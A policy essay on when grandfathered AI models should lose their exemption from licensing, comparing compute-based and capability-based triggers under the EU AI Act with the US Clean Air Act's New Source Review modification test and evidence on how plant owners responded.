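# When an exempt AI model should need a full licence: triggers based on added compute and triggers based on measured capability

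## Exemptions for existing AI models and how they can end

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) would require developers to get a public authority's permission before they train or release an advanced model. To get a licence, a developer might have to test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft, report serious incidents and admit inspectors. Regulators of medicines and nuclear power stations already work in roughly this way. No international licensing regime for AI exists yet, so evidence on how one would work comes from regional law (mainly the European Union's AI Act), treaty proposals and older regimes in other industries.

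When a licensing law for AI models takes effect, many models will already be in use. Lawmakers often exempt what already exists from a new rule, either for a set time or indefinitely, which is called grandfathering. An AI model excused from full licensing for this reason is an exempt model. But developers keep changing their models after release, and at some point a model has changed so much that it is no longer the one lawmakers meant to exempt. A law that grandfathers models indefinitely therefore needs a trigger, which is an event or measurement that ends the exemption and makes the full rules apply.

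### What changes when a model changes

A modern AI model consists of weights and an architecture. The weights, or parameters, are numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts. The architecture determines how those numbers combine with an input to produce an output. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes these two elements as the working definition of a model, and defines an AI system as the model plus further components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The distinction matters because some exemptions apply to models and others to systems, but official texts draw it badly. Sun and colleagues found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms in the academic and official literature, and only 43 of "AI model" and related terms. Some laws define a subtype, such as the general-purpose model, without defining the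 model itself.

Training has two stages. Pre-training is the large first run, in which the model acquires its general abilities from a huge body of text, images or other data. Post-training is all the training after that, including fine-tuning on smaller, selected sets of examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scored well. Developers count training compute, the computation used in training, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as a multiplication. The total is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data.

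A developer can train an old set of weights further at any time. The product may keep its name while its abilities change a great deal.

### Why lawmakers exempt existing models

Businesses build on the models that are on sale. A retailer that has fine-tuned a model for its customer-service chatbot would lose that work if supplying the model suddenly became unlawful. A retroactive licence condition would also penalise the developer for decisions about data, testing and record-keeping that were lawful when it made them.

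Developers also cannot meet some conditions late. A developer that kept no proper record of its training data cannot create one years afterwards. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow for this. Providers of older models need not retrain them, or make them "unlearn" data, where that is not possible, where information about the training data is missing, or where recovering it would be a disproportionate burden. They must disclose and justify each such gap. The law firm Orrick, in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), notes that the final guidelines are more explicit on this than the draft. This relief has no end date of its own, so a small part of the European exemption may be permanent.

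Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, while others post the weights for anyone to download. An authority can order the first kind of developer to switch a model off. It can order the second kind to take down the download page, but copies will remain on machines around the world that the developer, and often the authority, cannot reach. A licence requirement would make the developer responsible for copies it cannot control, which is a strong reason to exempt weights that are already published. This reason does not apply to models that run only on their owners' servers, or to further training of either kind of model.

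The law firm Simmons & Simmons makes the fullest case for a generous exemption in *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), written shortly before the Commission issued its guidelines. It argues that every modified version of an exempt model should also be exempt, and that it would be "farcical" for a change to a few parameters to trigger duties when the whole original model had none. The firm adds that documenting a change to the architecture means little if the original architecture was never documented for regulators, and that small companies that fine-tune other people's models would carry a burden the original developers escaped. It also argues that any line between minor and substantial modifications risks being arbitrary and hard to apply.

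These are good arguments for exempting small changes and small companies. They do not justify exempting all modifications, because that exemption would also cover a developer that spent as much on retraining its old model as it had spent on building it. The worry about drawing an arbitrary line is reasonable, but having no line benefits the largest developers most.

A company that owns an exempt model and wants a more capable product can either pre-train a new model and apply for a licence, which involves tests and delay, or keep training the old model without applying. As long as further training yields comparable gains, the exemption gives the company an incentive to keep training the old model. A newcomer without an exempt model has to apply for a licence. Grandfathering is usually based on the expectation that old stock will wear out and leave the market, but model weights do not wear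 out, and an exemption that no upgrade can end gives companies a reason to keep them. The United States had the same problem in the 1970s, when the Clean Air Act exempted existing power plants from the standards it set for new ones.

### Two exemptions in European law

The AI Act lets providers release general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable kind that underlie chatbots, without a licence or other prior approval. Providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If a model has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 111 sets out how the Act applies to models already on the market.

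Under Article 111(3) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that the 2026 amendment left this wording unchanged. The exemption therefore has a fixed end date and, on its face, no trigger that would end it earlier. The article leaves open whether a model still qualifies if its provider retrains it during those two years.

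The European Commission says the exemption covers such models "throughout their entire lifecycle". It considers that lifecycle to begin with the start of the large pre-training run, and it treats everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as development of the same model. It takes this approach because developers merge the weights of several models, compress models by storing each weight less precisely (quantisation), or train one model on the outputs of another (distillation), and these practices make it hard to say where one model stops and the next begins.

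The Commission introduces this broad idea of a lifecycle to explain why a provider's duties continue after release. As intended, it stops the provider of a model under the full rules from shedding its duties by calling an update a revision. But the same idea also lets an exempt model keep its exemption through every update. On the Commission's reading, a provider that released a model in June 2025 and then doubled its training compute through reinforcement learning would still have until August 2027 to comply.

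The law firm Clifford Chance is more cautious in *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), which finds only that the guidelines "lend weight to an argument" for this result, with an exception where the provider carries out a new large pre-training run. That caution seems excessive on the main point, since the passage on the exemption refers directly to the section that defines the lifecycle. The exception is less clear, because the Commission defines a large pre-training run by its purpose, to build general capabilities from a large amount of data, and sets no numerical threshold. A provider that trains an old model on a great deal of new general data could argue either way about whether this counts as such a run. The guidelines also do not bind anyone outside the Commission, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

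According to Clifford Chance, the European Commission's earlier working documents treated a provider's own modification as a distinct model once it used more than a third of the original training compute. The final guidelines kept that threshold only for other companies that modify the model. An outside company that heavily retrains an exempt model therefore takes on duties for its modification, while the original developer, which usually has more compute and knows the model better, can do the same without taking on any duties until 2027. The Commission justifies the rule for outside companies on the ground that the original provider cannot foresee how their changes will alter the risk. That makes sense where the original provider is already assessing the risk of its own changes, but the law does not yet require it to do so for an exempt model.

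The end date limits the exemption's harm, but the last year matters more than the first because the Commission could not enforce the rules against anyone until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Until August 2027, how far those powers apply to a provider depends partly on whether its product counts as an old model.

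Article 111(2) takes the opposite approach. It covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, education, migration control and biometric identification, and those built into certain regulated products. Before selling such a system, a provider must show that it meets the Act's requirements through a conformity assessment, which is the closest the Act comes to a licence. Systems already on the market before the cut-off date are exempt unless, from that date, they are "subject to significant changes in their designs". Otherwise the exemption never expires for most private users, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

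The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved the cut-off for this exemption from 2 August 2026 to the date on which the high-risk rules begin to apply. That date is now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so the exemption also covers systems first sold during the extra sixteen months or two years. The amendment's recitals, the explanatory passages before the binding articles, add that a manufacturer that has lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may go on selling units of the same type and model without new certification, provided the design stays the same. A significant change to the design after the cut-off brings in all the high-risk rules, including conformity assessment, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

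The law does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant. The recital refers to both a design that "remains unchanged" and "any significant change", and modest changes fit neither description. The Act defines a related term, "substantial modification", as a change that the provider's initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose. This definition suits exempt systems poorly because they never had an initial assessment under the Act. A company that replaces the model inside an old recruitment system with a much stronger one has very probably changed the design significantly. It is harder to judge whether a company that retrains its existing model every month has done so, because the Act sets no numerical threshold.

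### Two kinds of trigger, and three tests for them

Lawmakers who want a more precise standard than "significant" can base the trigger on what the owner does to the model or on what the model can do afterwards. An input trigger ends the exemption when the owner adds more than a set amount of training compute or alters the architecture. A capability trigger ends it when tests show that the model's abilities have grown by more than a set amount. Both triggers need a baseline, which is the earlier state of the model that the change is measured from.

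The European Commission's rule for outside parties who modify a model combines the two triggers. The stated standard is a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, but the working indicator is the compute spent on the modification. Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability. It prefers compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily, whereas it considers a precise list of the capabilities that make a model general-purpose infeasible. It has left open the option of using benchmarks, or standard tests of ability, in future. The disagreement over which trigger to use is largely about whether the convenience of measuring compute justifies its errors as a proxy.

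A trigger should be hard to game. An owner who wants to avoid it might, for instance, divide one large upgrade into several small ones, and so obtain the improvement that the law is meant to catch while staying under the threshold. A trigger must also be measurable, so that two competent examiners looking at the same change reach the same answer, within a known margin of error and early enough to act on it. Under an international regime, each state must also be able to verify that developers in another state have followed the rules, without relying on that state's word or obtaining the weights or other secrets that it will want to protect. This last requirement mostly does not arise under a purely domestic law.

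A fixed end date like the one in Article 111(3) does well on all of these. A developer can rush a model out before the cut-off, but after that has little room to game the rule, and anyone can check when the exemption ends. Its weakness is that the date doesn't depend on the model. A date close enough to prevent large unlicensed upgrades may give users too little time to adapt, and a distant one allows years of such upgrades. Where lawmakers choose a long or permanent exemption, as they did for high-risk systems, they need a trigger that can end it.

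## The Clean Air Act test for a modified plant

The US Clean Air Act has contained a trigger of this kind since the 1970s. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set emission standards for new plants. In 1977 it added New Source Review, a programme that requires owners to get a permit before building a large source of pollution. Both measures exempted existing plants until their owners modified them, so owners had a lot of money at stake in whether a change counted as a "modification".

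A permit is costly because of its conditions. Where the local air meets national standards, the owner must fit the best available control technology, show that the plant will not push pollution above those standards and go through a public hearing. Where the air fails the standards, the owner must meet the lowest achievable emission rate. On a large coal-fired unit, equipment to remove sulphur dioxide can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Going ahead without a permit can also be expensive. In a case against EES Coke, a subsidiary of the Michigan company DTE Energy, a court imposed a $100 million civil penalty, ordered another $20 million of community mitigation and told EES Coke to obtain a New Source Review permit, according to the law firm Sidley, in *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects*.

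### A change and an increase

The Act defines a modification as "any physical change in, or change in the method of operation of," a plant if the change "increases the amount of any air pollutant emitted" by it or makes it emit a pollutant it did not emit before. The owner must make a change, and the change must increase emissions. People often say that an old plant loses its exemption when its owner upgrades it, which omits the emissions requirement. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews EPA's national rules, held in 2005 that the Act requires both a change and an increase in emissions, and relied on that holding again in July 2026 in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency*, published by FindLaw.

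A power company therefore keeps its exemption if it rebuilds a boiler at great expense but emissions stay level, or if it burns far more coal than it did last year without changing the plant. The Act requires both a change to the plant and a rise in emissions, which for an AI model would correspond to requiring both added compute and a measured rise in capability.

Either requirement can decide nearly every case, depending on how EPA and the courts read it. If "change" excludes most repairs and replacements, few projects reach the emissions calculation. If it covers almost everything an owner does, the outcome depends on which years the owner compares in that calculation and whether it uses hourly or annual emissions. Owners have generally argued for a narrow reading of both requirements and environmental groups for a broad one. EPA has moved between them from one administration to the next.

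### The test in order

EPA's regulation turns the definition into a series of questions. The version for areas with acceptable air is *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. It applies to "major" plants. A large fossil-fuel power station is major if it emits, or could emit, at least 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant. For most other kinds of plant, the threshold is 250 tons.

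The owner must first determine whether the work counts as a change. The regulation excludes "routine maintenance, repair and replacement" but does not define "routine". EPA has judged this case by case, based on the nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost of the work. Patching a few leaking boiler tubes during an annual shutdown is routine, but replacing the whole tube assembly once in thirty years is much harder to defend as routine. Power companies have argued that such a job is still routine if most of the industry does it at some point, while EPA's enforcement lawyers have stressed how rarely it happens at any one unit.

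The regulation also excludes an increase in operating hours or in the rate of production, unless a permit condition forbids it. A power station has to follow demand, so it would be unworkable to require a construction permit whenever a cold winter kept the boilers running longer. The regulation also excludes a change of ownership, and a switch to a fuel that the plant could already burn before 6 January 1975, unless a permit forbids the switch.

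If there is a change and no exclusion applies, the owner works out the plant's baseline, meaning its past emissions. For a power-station unit, this is the average annual rate over any 24 consecutive months the owner chooses from the five years before construction. EPA can allow a different period if it better represents normal operation. Owners of other kinds of plant can choose from the previous ten years. The owner may choose different months for each pollutant, but for any one pollutant it must use the same months for every unit it is changing. It must also subtract emissions that exceeded a legal limit at the time. A higher baseline leaves more room for emissions to grow, so owners have a strong incentive to choose their busiest 24 months.

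Next the owner forecasts emissions after the project. It takes the highest annual figure it expects in any of the five years after the unit returns to regular service. The period is ten years if the project increases the unit's capacity, or its potential to emit the pollutant, and running the unit at full use would cause a significant increase. The forecast must take account of the unit's operating history, the company's highest projections of business activity and what it has told other regulators. The owner then leaves out any emissions that meet two conditions: the unit could have produced them during the baseline period, and they are unrelated to the project. Growth in customers' demand is the regulation's own example. The calculation is:

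Increase = forecast emissions − emissions unrelated to the project − baseline emissions

An owner that prefers not to forecast a unit's emissions can use its potential to emit, which is roughly what the unit would emit running at full capacity all year within its legal limits. The owner must use that figure for an entirely new unit.

The increase must also be significant. The threshold is 40 tons a year for sulphur dioxide and for nitrogen oxides, 100 tons for carbon monoxide and 0.6 tons for lead. These are fixed amounts, so a plant that already emits 50,000 tons of sulphur dioxide has the same 40-ton threshold as one that emits 500.

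A plant stays exempt despite a significant increase if reductions elsewhere at the plant cancel it out. In *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that only a net increase across the whole plant counts. An owner whose project exceeds the threshold therefore includes the plant's other increases and reductions, starting five years before construction. A reduction counts only if the authorities could enforce it in practice. The same ruling let EPA disregard trivial increases, which is the legal basis for thresholds such as the 40-ton one.

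The owner does these calculations, usually without EPA's approval. If the owner concludes that it needs no permit but there is a "reasonable possibility" of a significant increase, it must keep records. The D.C. Circuit found the original version of this duty too vague, and in 2007 EPA defined "reasonable possibility" to include any forecast increase of at least half the threshold, which is 20 tons for sulphur dioxide. A project that causes significant increases, both by itself and across the plant, is a major modification whatever the owner predicted.

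### One renovation measured two ways

Suppose a coal-fired unit emits 1,000 pounds of sulphur dioxide an hour. Breakdowns limit it to 6,000 hours a year, so it emits 6 million pounds, or 3,000 US tons. The owner replaces the boiler's worn parts, and the unit can then run for 7,000 hours a year and emit 3,500 tons.

The unit's hourly emissions have not increased, but its annual emissions have risen by 500 tons, more than twelve times the 40-ton threshold. Running it for 80 extra hours, or a little over three days, would be enough to reach that threshold.

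EPA uses both measures in different programmes. Its performance standards for new plants, which date from the 1970 law, apply to an existing plant when a change raises its hourly emission rate. New Source Review counts tons per year. Small changes to the facts of the example alter the result under each:

| What happens at the unit | Pounds per hour, before and after | Tons per year, before and after | Hourly measure | Annual measure |
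|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renovation allows 1,000 more hours | 1,000 and 1,000 | 3,000 and 3,500 | No increase | Significant increase |
| Same renovation, but the owner's chosen baseline years averaged 6,950 hours | 1,000 and 1,000 | 3,475 and 3,500 | No increase | Increase of 25 tons, below the threshold |
| Renovation raises the hourly rate, but the unit then runs only 5,400 hours | 1,000 and 1,100 | 3,000 and 2,970 | Increase | No increase |
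| Unit runs 1,000 more hours with no renovation | 1,000 and 1,000 | 3,000 and 3,500 | No change to the plant | No change to the plant |

The hourly emissions rate depends mainly on the equipment, so it is easier to predict. The annual total is harder to forecast because it also depends on how much the owner runs the unit, but it better reflects how much pollution reaches people nearby. An hourly measure would let an owner extend an old unit's life by decades without a permit, as long as its hourly emissions did not rise.

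The owner in the example might argue that the extra 500 tons should be excluded because they came from growth in demand. That argument fails if breakdowns had kept the unit to 6,000 hours, because the renovation made the extra hours possible. It could succeed if the unit had been fit to run for 7,000 hours all along and had stood idle for lack of customers. Real cases often mix the two, and the owner knows far more than the regulator about which explanation is true.

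### Replacements as changes

In the 1980s, Wisconsin Electric Power Company planned to renovate its Port Washington plant, whose five coal-fired units dated from 1935 to 1950. The work included replacing large steam drums and air heaters, and it would have kept the plant running until about 2010. The company argued that replacing an old part with an equivalent new one did not change the plant. In *WEPCO v. Reilly* (1990), the federal appeals court in Chicago disagreed, holding that a like-for-like replacement is a physical change. It also upheld EPA's view that work on this scale was not routine. The company's reading would have let an owner renew an old plant one component at a time and put off the modern standards indefinitely.

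The court rejected EPA's emissions calculation for the company's New Source Review permit, which compared the plant's actual past emissions with what it would emit if it ran continuously all year. It held that EPA could not simply assume continuous running at a plant with a long operating record, and it sent that part of the decision back to the agency. EPA responded in 1992 by letting power companies compare past emissions with a forecast of future ones, and in 2002 it extended the method to other industries. *WEPCO* made it harder for owners to deny that they had changed a plant, but it also led to a test that relies on owners' own forecasts.

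In 2003 EPA tried to exempt most replacements from the test. Under its rule, a replacement automatically counted as routine if the new part did the same job, left the unit's basic design unchanged and cost no more than 20% of the cost of replacing the whole unit. This applied even if annual emissions rose, as long as the unit stayed within its existing legal limits. An owner could in principle have renewed a unit in five or six such projects without a permit.

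The D.C. Circuit suspended the rule before it took effect and struck it down in *New York v. EPA* (2006). The court held that EPA could not read Congress's phrase "any physical change" to exclude costly replacements that raise emissions. The decision left owners and regulators with the judgement about what is routine, which is harder to check than a percentage of cost and gives an owner little certainty before spending the money. But the 20% threshold was clear only because it did not account for the increase in emissions that the Act is meant to catch.

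### Baselines and the choice of measure

A year earlier, in a separate case also called *New York v. EPA* (2005), the same court reviewed the 2002 rules on baselines. Environmental groups and several states objected that an owner could choose an unusually busy period from up to ten years earlier as the baseline. A plant whose emissions had since fallen could then raise them back to the old level without any increase appearing in the calculation. The court allowed the ten-year period, largely because it deferred to EPA's judgement. But it struck down two other parts of the rules, which exempted units with recent pollution controls and projects meant to control pollution, because both exemptions allowed changes that increased emissions without a permit.

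The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in 2024. In *Environmental Defense Fund*, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that it would not defer to EPA in the same way today, but it still treated the 2005 ruling on baselines as binding precedent.

The dispute over hourly and annual emissions reached the Supreme Court in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Between 1988 and 2000, Duke Energy carried out 29 projects at coal-fired plants in North and South Carolina, mostly to replace or redesign assemblies of boiler tubes. The government argued that the renovated units would run longer and so emit more each year. Duke answered that the units' hourly emission rates had not gone up, which is the position of the owner in the first row of the table above. An appeals court had sided with Duke because Congress defined "modification" once, in the section on performance standards,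 and referred back to that definition for New Source Review. The court concluded that EPA had to use the same hourly measure for both programmes.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that EPA may interpret one statutory definition differently in two programmes with different purposes, and that the New Source Review regulation could not reasonably be read as an hourly test because it measured emissions in tons per year. Duke also relied on the exclusion for longer operating hours, which the Court took to mean that longer hours are not a change in themselves. If an owner makes a physical change, the extra hours that result still count towards the increase in emissions.

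Without this reading, the exclusion for operating hours would have left out most of the emissions that life-extension projects cause, and the annual measure would have produced much the same results as the hourly one. The Court did not hold that the Act requires an annual measure, however, and Congress can still replace it.

### Challenging an owner's forecast

In 2010 DTE Energy spent about $65 million renovating one unit of its coal-fired plant in Monroe, Michigan. The day before work began, the company told the state that it expected emissions to rise by thousands of tons a year. It attributed the whole increase to growth in demand, excluded that increase from the calculation and concluded that it needed no permit. The government sued within months. The trial court dismissed the case because the regulation left the forecast to the owner and emissions had not yet risen.

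The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, revived the case in *United States v. DTE Energy* (2013). It held that an owner does not need EPA's approval for a forecast, but that EPA can sue if the owner did not follow the regulation in making it. The government could therefore test in court whether DTE had any basis for attributing the entire increase to demand.

The trial court then dismissed the case again, this time because the unit's emissions had not risen after the renovation. In 2017 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision too, by two votes to one. The majority concluded that the government could still challenge a forecast made before the work, even if emissions did not rise afterwards. The two judges in the majority wrote separately, and one joined the result only because she considered the 2013 decision binding.

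That result seems right for a permit required before construction. An owner facing a lawsuit can hold down emissions for a few years by running the unit less, and by the time emissions rise, the new equipment is in place. The dissenting judge was concerned that this lets the government pursue an owner whose emissions never rose, and that concern still has some merit. The two *DTE* rulings leave unclear how much evidence an owner needs to attribute an increase to demand, and how far EPA can go in disputing that evidence.

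### EPA's changes in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 EPA has changed how it applies the test but has mostly left the test in the regulation as it was. EPA first adopted a policy on forecasts in December 2017, after the second *DTE* ruling. Its administrator Michael Regan withdrew the policy in *New Source Review Preconstruction Permitting Requirements* (2022), and his successor, Lee Zeldin, reinstated it on 15 September 2025 in *EPA Policy on Enforceability and Use of the Actual-to-Projected-Actual Applicability Test* (2025). Under the policy, EPA will not "second guess" a forecast if the owner has followed the regulation's requirements for making one, as the consultancy ALL4 explains in *Recent New Source Review Guidance Updates*. EPA also does not intend to bring enforcement cases unless emissions increase significantly after the project.

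Zeldin's memorandum justifies this policy as a way to reduce uncertainty. It rightly points out that no later court decision has clarified the issues and that Regan's withdrawal offered neither reasons nor an alternative. But the Sixth Circuit had already decided that the government may sue before emissions rise, and EPA is now choosing not to use that power. The policy does not bind the courts, and a future administrator can reverse it, as Regan did with the earlier one.

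Three days later, Zeldin's *New Source Review Program "Reactivation Policy"* (2025) ended EPA's practice of presuming that a plant idle for two years or more had closed permanently. The owner then needed a new-plant permit to restart it, unless the owner could show that it had always meant to reopen the plant. A federal appeals court had rejected this reasoning in 2023, in a case about an oil refinery on St. Croix, US Virgin Islands, because the Act requires permits for construction and modification and a restart is neither. EPA now applies that reading nationwide and does not count a restart as a change in the method of operation. Physical work to restart a plant can still be a modification if it increases emissions enough. States may keep stricter rules.

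EPA also decided in July 2025 not to define more precisely what counts as a single project. The definition matters because, under a rule EPA adopted in 2020, an owner may subtract a project's emission reductions from its increases at the first stage of the calculation, before considering the rest of the plant. A 2024 proposal would have defined "project", required more records and made the promised reductions enforceable. EPA withdrew it in *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2025), concluding that terms such as "substantially related" were too vague for a binding definition and that nobody had shown examples of owners grouping changes wrongly in past permit decisions.

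Environmental groups challenged the 2020 rule, and the D.C. Circuit upheld it on 28 July 2026. Its opinion in *Environmental Defense Fund* nevertheless includes an example of how the rule could fail. In the example, the threshold is 40 tons, and a plant makes three changes that add 30 tons, add 60 tons and remove 25 tons. If the owner treats the last two as one project, that project adds 35 tons and the remaining change adds 30, so both fall below the threshold although the plant's emissions have risen by 65 tons. The court was satisfied that the Act's own definition, EPA's non-binding guidance and the threat of enforcement would restrain owners from grouping unrelated changes.

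The timing of reductions troubled the court more, because the 2020 rule sets no deadline for a reduction to follow an increase. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, was building two gas turbines at its Cumberland coal plant without a New Source Review permit, relying on reductions from later retiring the older units. Until then, the old and new units could run together. The judges accepted that some uses of the rule might be unlawful for this reason, but left the question for a challenge to a particular project. The law firm Liskow & Lewis, in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's NSR "Project Emissions Accounting" Rule* (2026), advises plant owners to keep checking whether their reductions meet the timing requirements.

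EPA proposed two changes to the permit process in 2026. In May, *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* proposed letting owners build the non-emitting parts of a plant before they have a permit. The SBA Office of Advocacy, in *EPA Proposes Revisions to New Source Review Permit Regulations* (2026), summarises the proposal as a distinction between building a source of pollution and building its non-emitting components or structures. The proposal would change when an owner needs a permit, but not which changes to a plant require one. In July, *Minor New Source Review Program Air Permitting Public Participation Requirements* (2026) proposed revising the rules on public participation in permits for smaller sources.

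The *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026), which a committee sent to the full U.S. House of Representatives in April, would go much further. A change would count as increasing emissions only if it raised the plant's maximum hourly rate above the highest rate achievable at any time in the previous ten years. New Source Review would still require a significant annual increase, so an owner would need a permit only if a change met both conditions. None of the four cases in the table above would then require one. The bill would also exempt changes designed to improve efficiency, reliability or safety, unless EPA found that the higher hourly rate would harm health or the environment. Some of those projects need permits today (*House Committee Passes Significant Clean Air Act Amendments*, Mondaq). Most life-extension work improves reliability, so a power company could argue that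 the exemption covers much of what the courts treated as modification in *WEPCO* and *Duke Energy*.

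## How plant owners responded, and what carries over to AI

Whether Congress should narrow the trigger depends partly on how owners have behaved under it. Economists predict that high standards for new plants will encourage owners to keep old ones running, and that the risk of losing the exemption will discourage owners from improving them. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, compare these owners to homeowners who want to avoid modern building codes. When they remodel, the homeowners may hire unlicensed contractors or keep just enough of the old structure to escape the new rules.

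### Longer lives for exempt plants

Congress expected exempt plants to close within a few decades. Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee told a hearing that most of the 200 coal-fired plants then more than 20 years old would shut within 5 to 20 years. But more than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018 (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022, *Still your grandfather's boiler*).

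The economist Robert Stavins concluded that exempting old equipment had slowed its replacement, made cleaner air more expensive and worked against lower emissions from power stations. Rankin (2007) quotes this conclusion in *Big Win for Environmentalists in New York v. EPA*, from the 2006 version of Stavins's *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*. In the 2005 version, Stavins accepts that such exemptions have long appealed to policymakers as efficient and fair. The legal scholars Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz argued in 2007 that New Source Review had lengthened the lives of existing boilers.

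Revesz later helped to test that argument in the 2022 study by Bialek and colleagues. They compared exempt coal boilers with boilers subject to New Source Review, controlling for the boilers' characteristics and for other federal and state rules on sulphur dioxide. An exempt boiler ran for about 800 more hours a year. It was also 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive any given year, a large difference given that fewer than 2% of the boilers in the sample retired in an average year. They estimate that exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less sulphur dioxide if the programme had covered them, and that the extra emissions in 1998 alone caused $65 billion in damage.

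Exempt boilers are nearly all older than regulated ones, so these estimates depend on how well the statistical controls separate the effect of the exemption from that of age. The rules reached boilers of different sizes and uses at different dates, which helps to separate the two. Earlier evidence is more mixed. A 1993 study by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, which Bushnell and Wolfram summarise, found that stricter rules for new plants had raised the average age of power-station equipment but had not significantly changed total emissions. Its data ended in 1983, though, only six years after New Source Review began. Bushnell and Wolfram's own evidence on retirements points towards longer plant lives, but they call it inconclusive.

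Bialek and colleagues also found that the exemption distorted owners' decisions less in states with strict sulphur dioxide rules of their own. Those rules applied to old plants too, so they narrowed the cost gap between old and new plants. An AI regime could likewise give developers of exempt models some duties from the start, such as reporting serious incidents, so that they have less to gain from staying exempt.

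### Fewer modifications

The best evidence from outside the power industry comes from *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (List, Millimet and McHone, 2004). The paper examines more than 2,500 decisions about whether to modify industrial plants in New York State, and more than 2,200 about whether to close them, between 1980 and 1990. Permits cost most where the local air fails national standards, so the paper matches plants in those areas with similar plants elsewhere. Owners facing the costlier permits modified their plants less often, but the rule did little to speed up the closure of old, dirty plants. If owners neither upgrade a plant nor close it, the trigger has kept in use the equipment that Congress hoped would be replaced.

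Power companies made much the same complaint after EPA tightened enforcement in the late 1990s. The National Coal Council, an industry-dominated advisory body, called New Source Review "the greatest current barrier to increased efficiency at existing units." The industry's favourite example was Detroit Edison's proposal in 2000 to replace ageing turbine blades with a newer design that would produce more electricity from the same fuel and break down less often. An EPA regional administrator ruled that this was a major modification, and Detroit Edison went ahead only after agreeing not to run the plant harder than before.

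The Federalist Society's *New Source Review* (2006) makes a legal version of this argument, that Congress did not mean repairs to trigger review unless they made an old plant the fundamental equivalent of a new one. That standard would exempt most useful repairs from review, but it would also let an owner make large improvements to an old plant as long as it stayed somewhat short of equivalent to a new one.

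Bushnell and Wolfram tested the industry's claim on nearly 900 coal-fired units at more than 300 plants. They compared plants without scrubbers, the costly equipment that removes sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas, with plants that already had them. Owners with scrubbers had little to fear from a permit, so their plants show what would have happened without the threat. Between 1998 and 2002, when enforcement was strictest, the plants without scrubbers cut capital spending by 6.1% relative to the others.

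That figure comes from the authors' preferred comparison, which left out the plants that had joined a sulphur dioxide trading scheme early. In several other comparisons, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. They found no loss of fuel efficiency, and their data were good enough to rule out a loss of even 1%. The final version, *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations* (Bushnell and Wolfram, 2012), reports the same pattern of less investment at vulnerable plants but no discernible effect on emissions or on inputs other than capital.

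So the industry was probably right that a broad trigger discourages investment, but wrong, or at least premature, about the harm this causes. Five years may be too short for neglected maintenance to affect fuel use, and spending seems to have recovered once the Bush administration relaxed enforcement. The consequences could be worse with AI. If any retraining might end a model's exemption, its developer has a reason to put off retraining that would make the model safer, such as training it to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks.

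### Responses to the threat of enforcement

For two decades most owners had little reason to worry about the trigger. According to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006), EPA estimated that permits issued in areas with acceptable air between 1997 and 2001 prevented 1.4 million tons of pollution a year. But EPA attributed about 90% of the benefit to new power stations, so modified plants contributed little. In 1998 EPA complained that power companies were making substantial changes to their units without reporting them. It asked boiler manufacturers what they had built since 1930 and how those units had been changed. Between November 1999 and December 2000 the government took action over 46 plants, citing work done as early as 1979.

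*Averting Regulatory Enforcement* (Keohane, Mansur and Voynov, 2007) studied what owners did while they waited to see whom EPA would sue. It used data on 249 coal-fired plants to estimate each plant's chance of being a target. Plants with large past increases in emissions, heavy investment or big corporate owners were the most likely targets. The paper also tracked monthly sulphur dioxide emissions from 1996 to 2000 at the oldest and dirtiest plants. Where the estimated chance of a lawsuit was 28 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), emissions fell by about 10% more in the months before the lawsuits. After EPA sued, emissions at the plants it named fell by an average of 18% from their earlier level.

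The owners cut emissions mainly by burning coal with less sulphur and generating less electricity. Neither step could undo an unpermitted renovation from the 1980s, but both seem to have worked, because plants that cut emissions at the last minute were less likely to end up in court. The air did get cleaner, but owners were responding to what they thought EPA would look at, which was not quite the same as the legal test.

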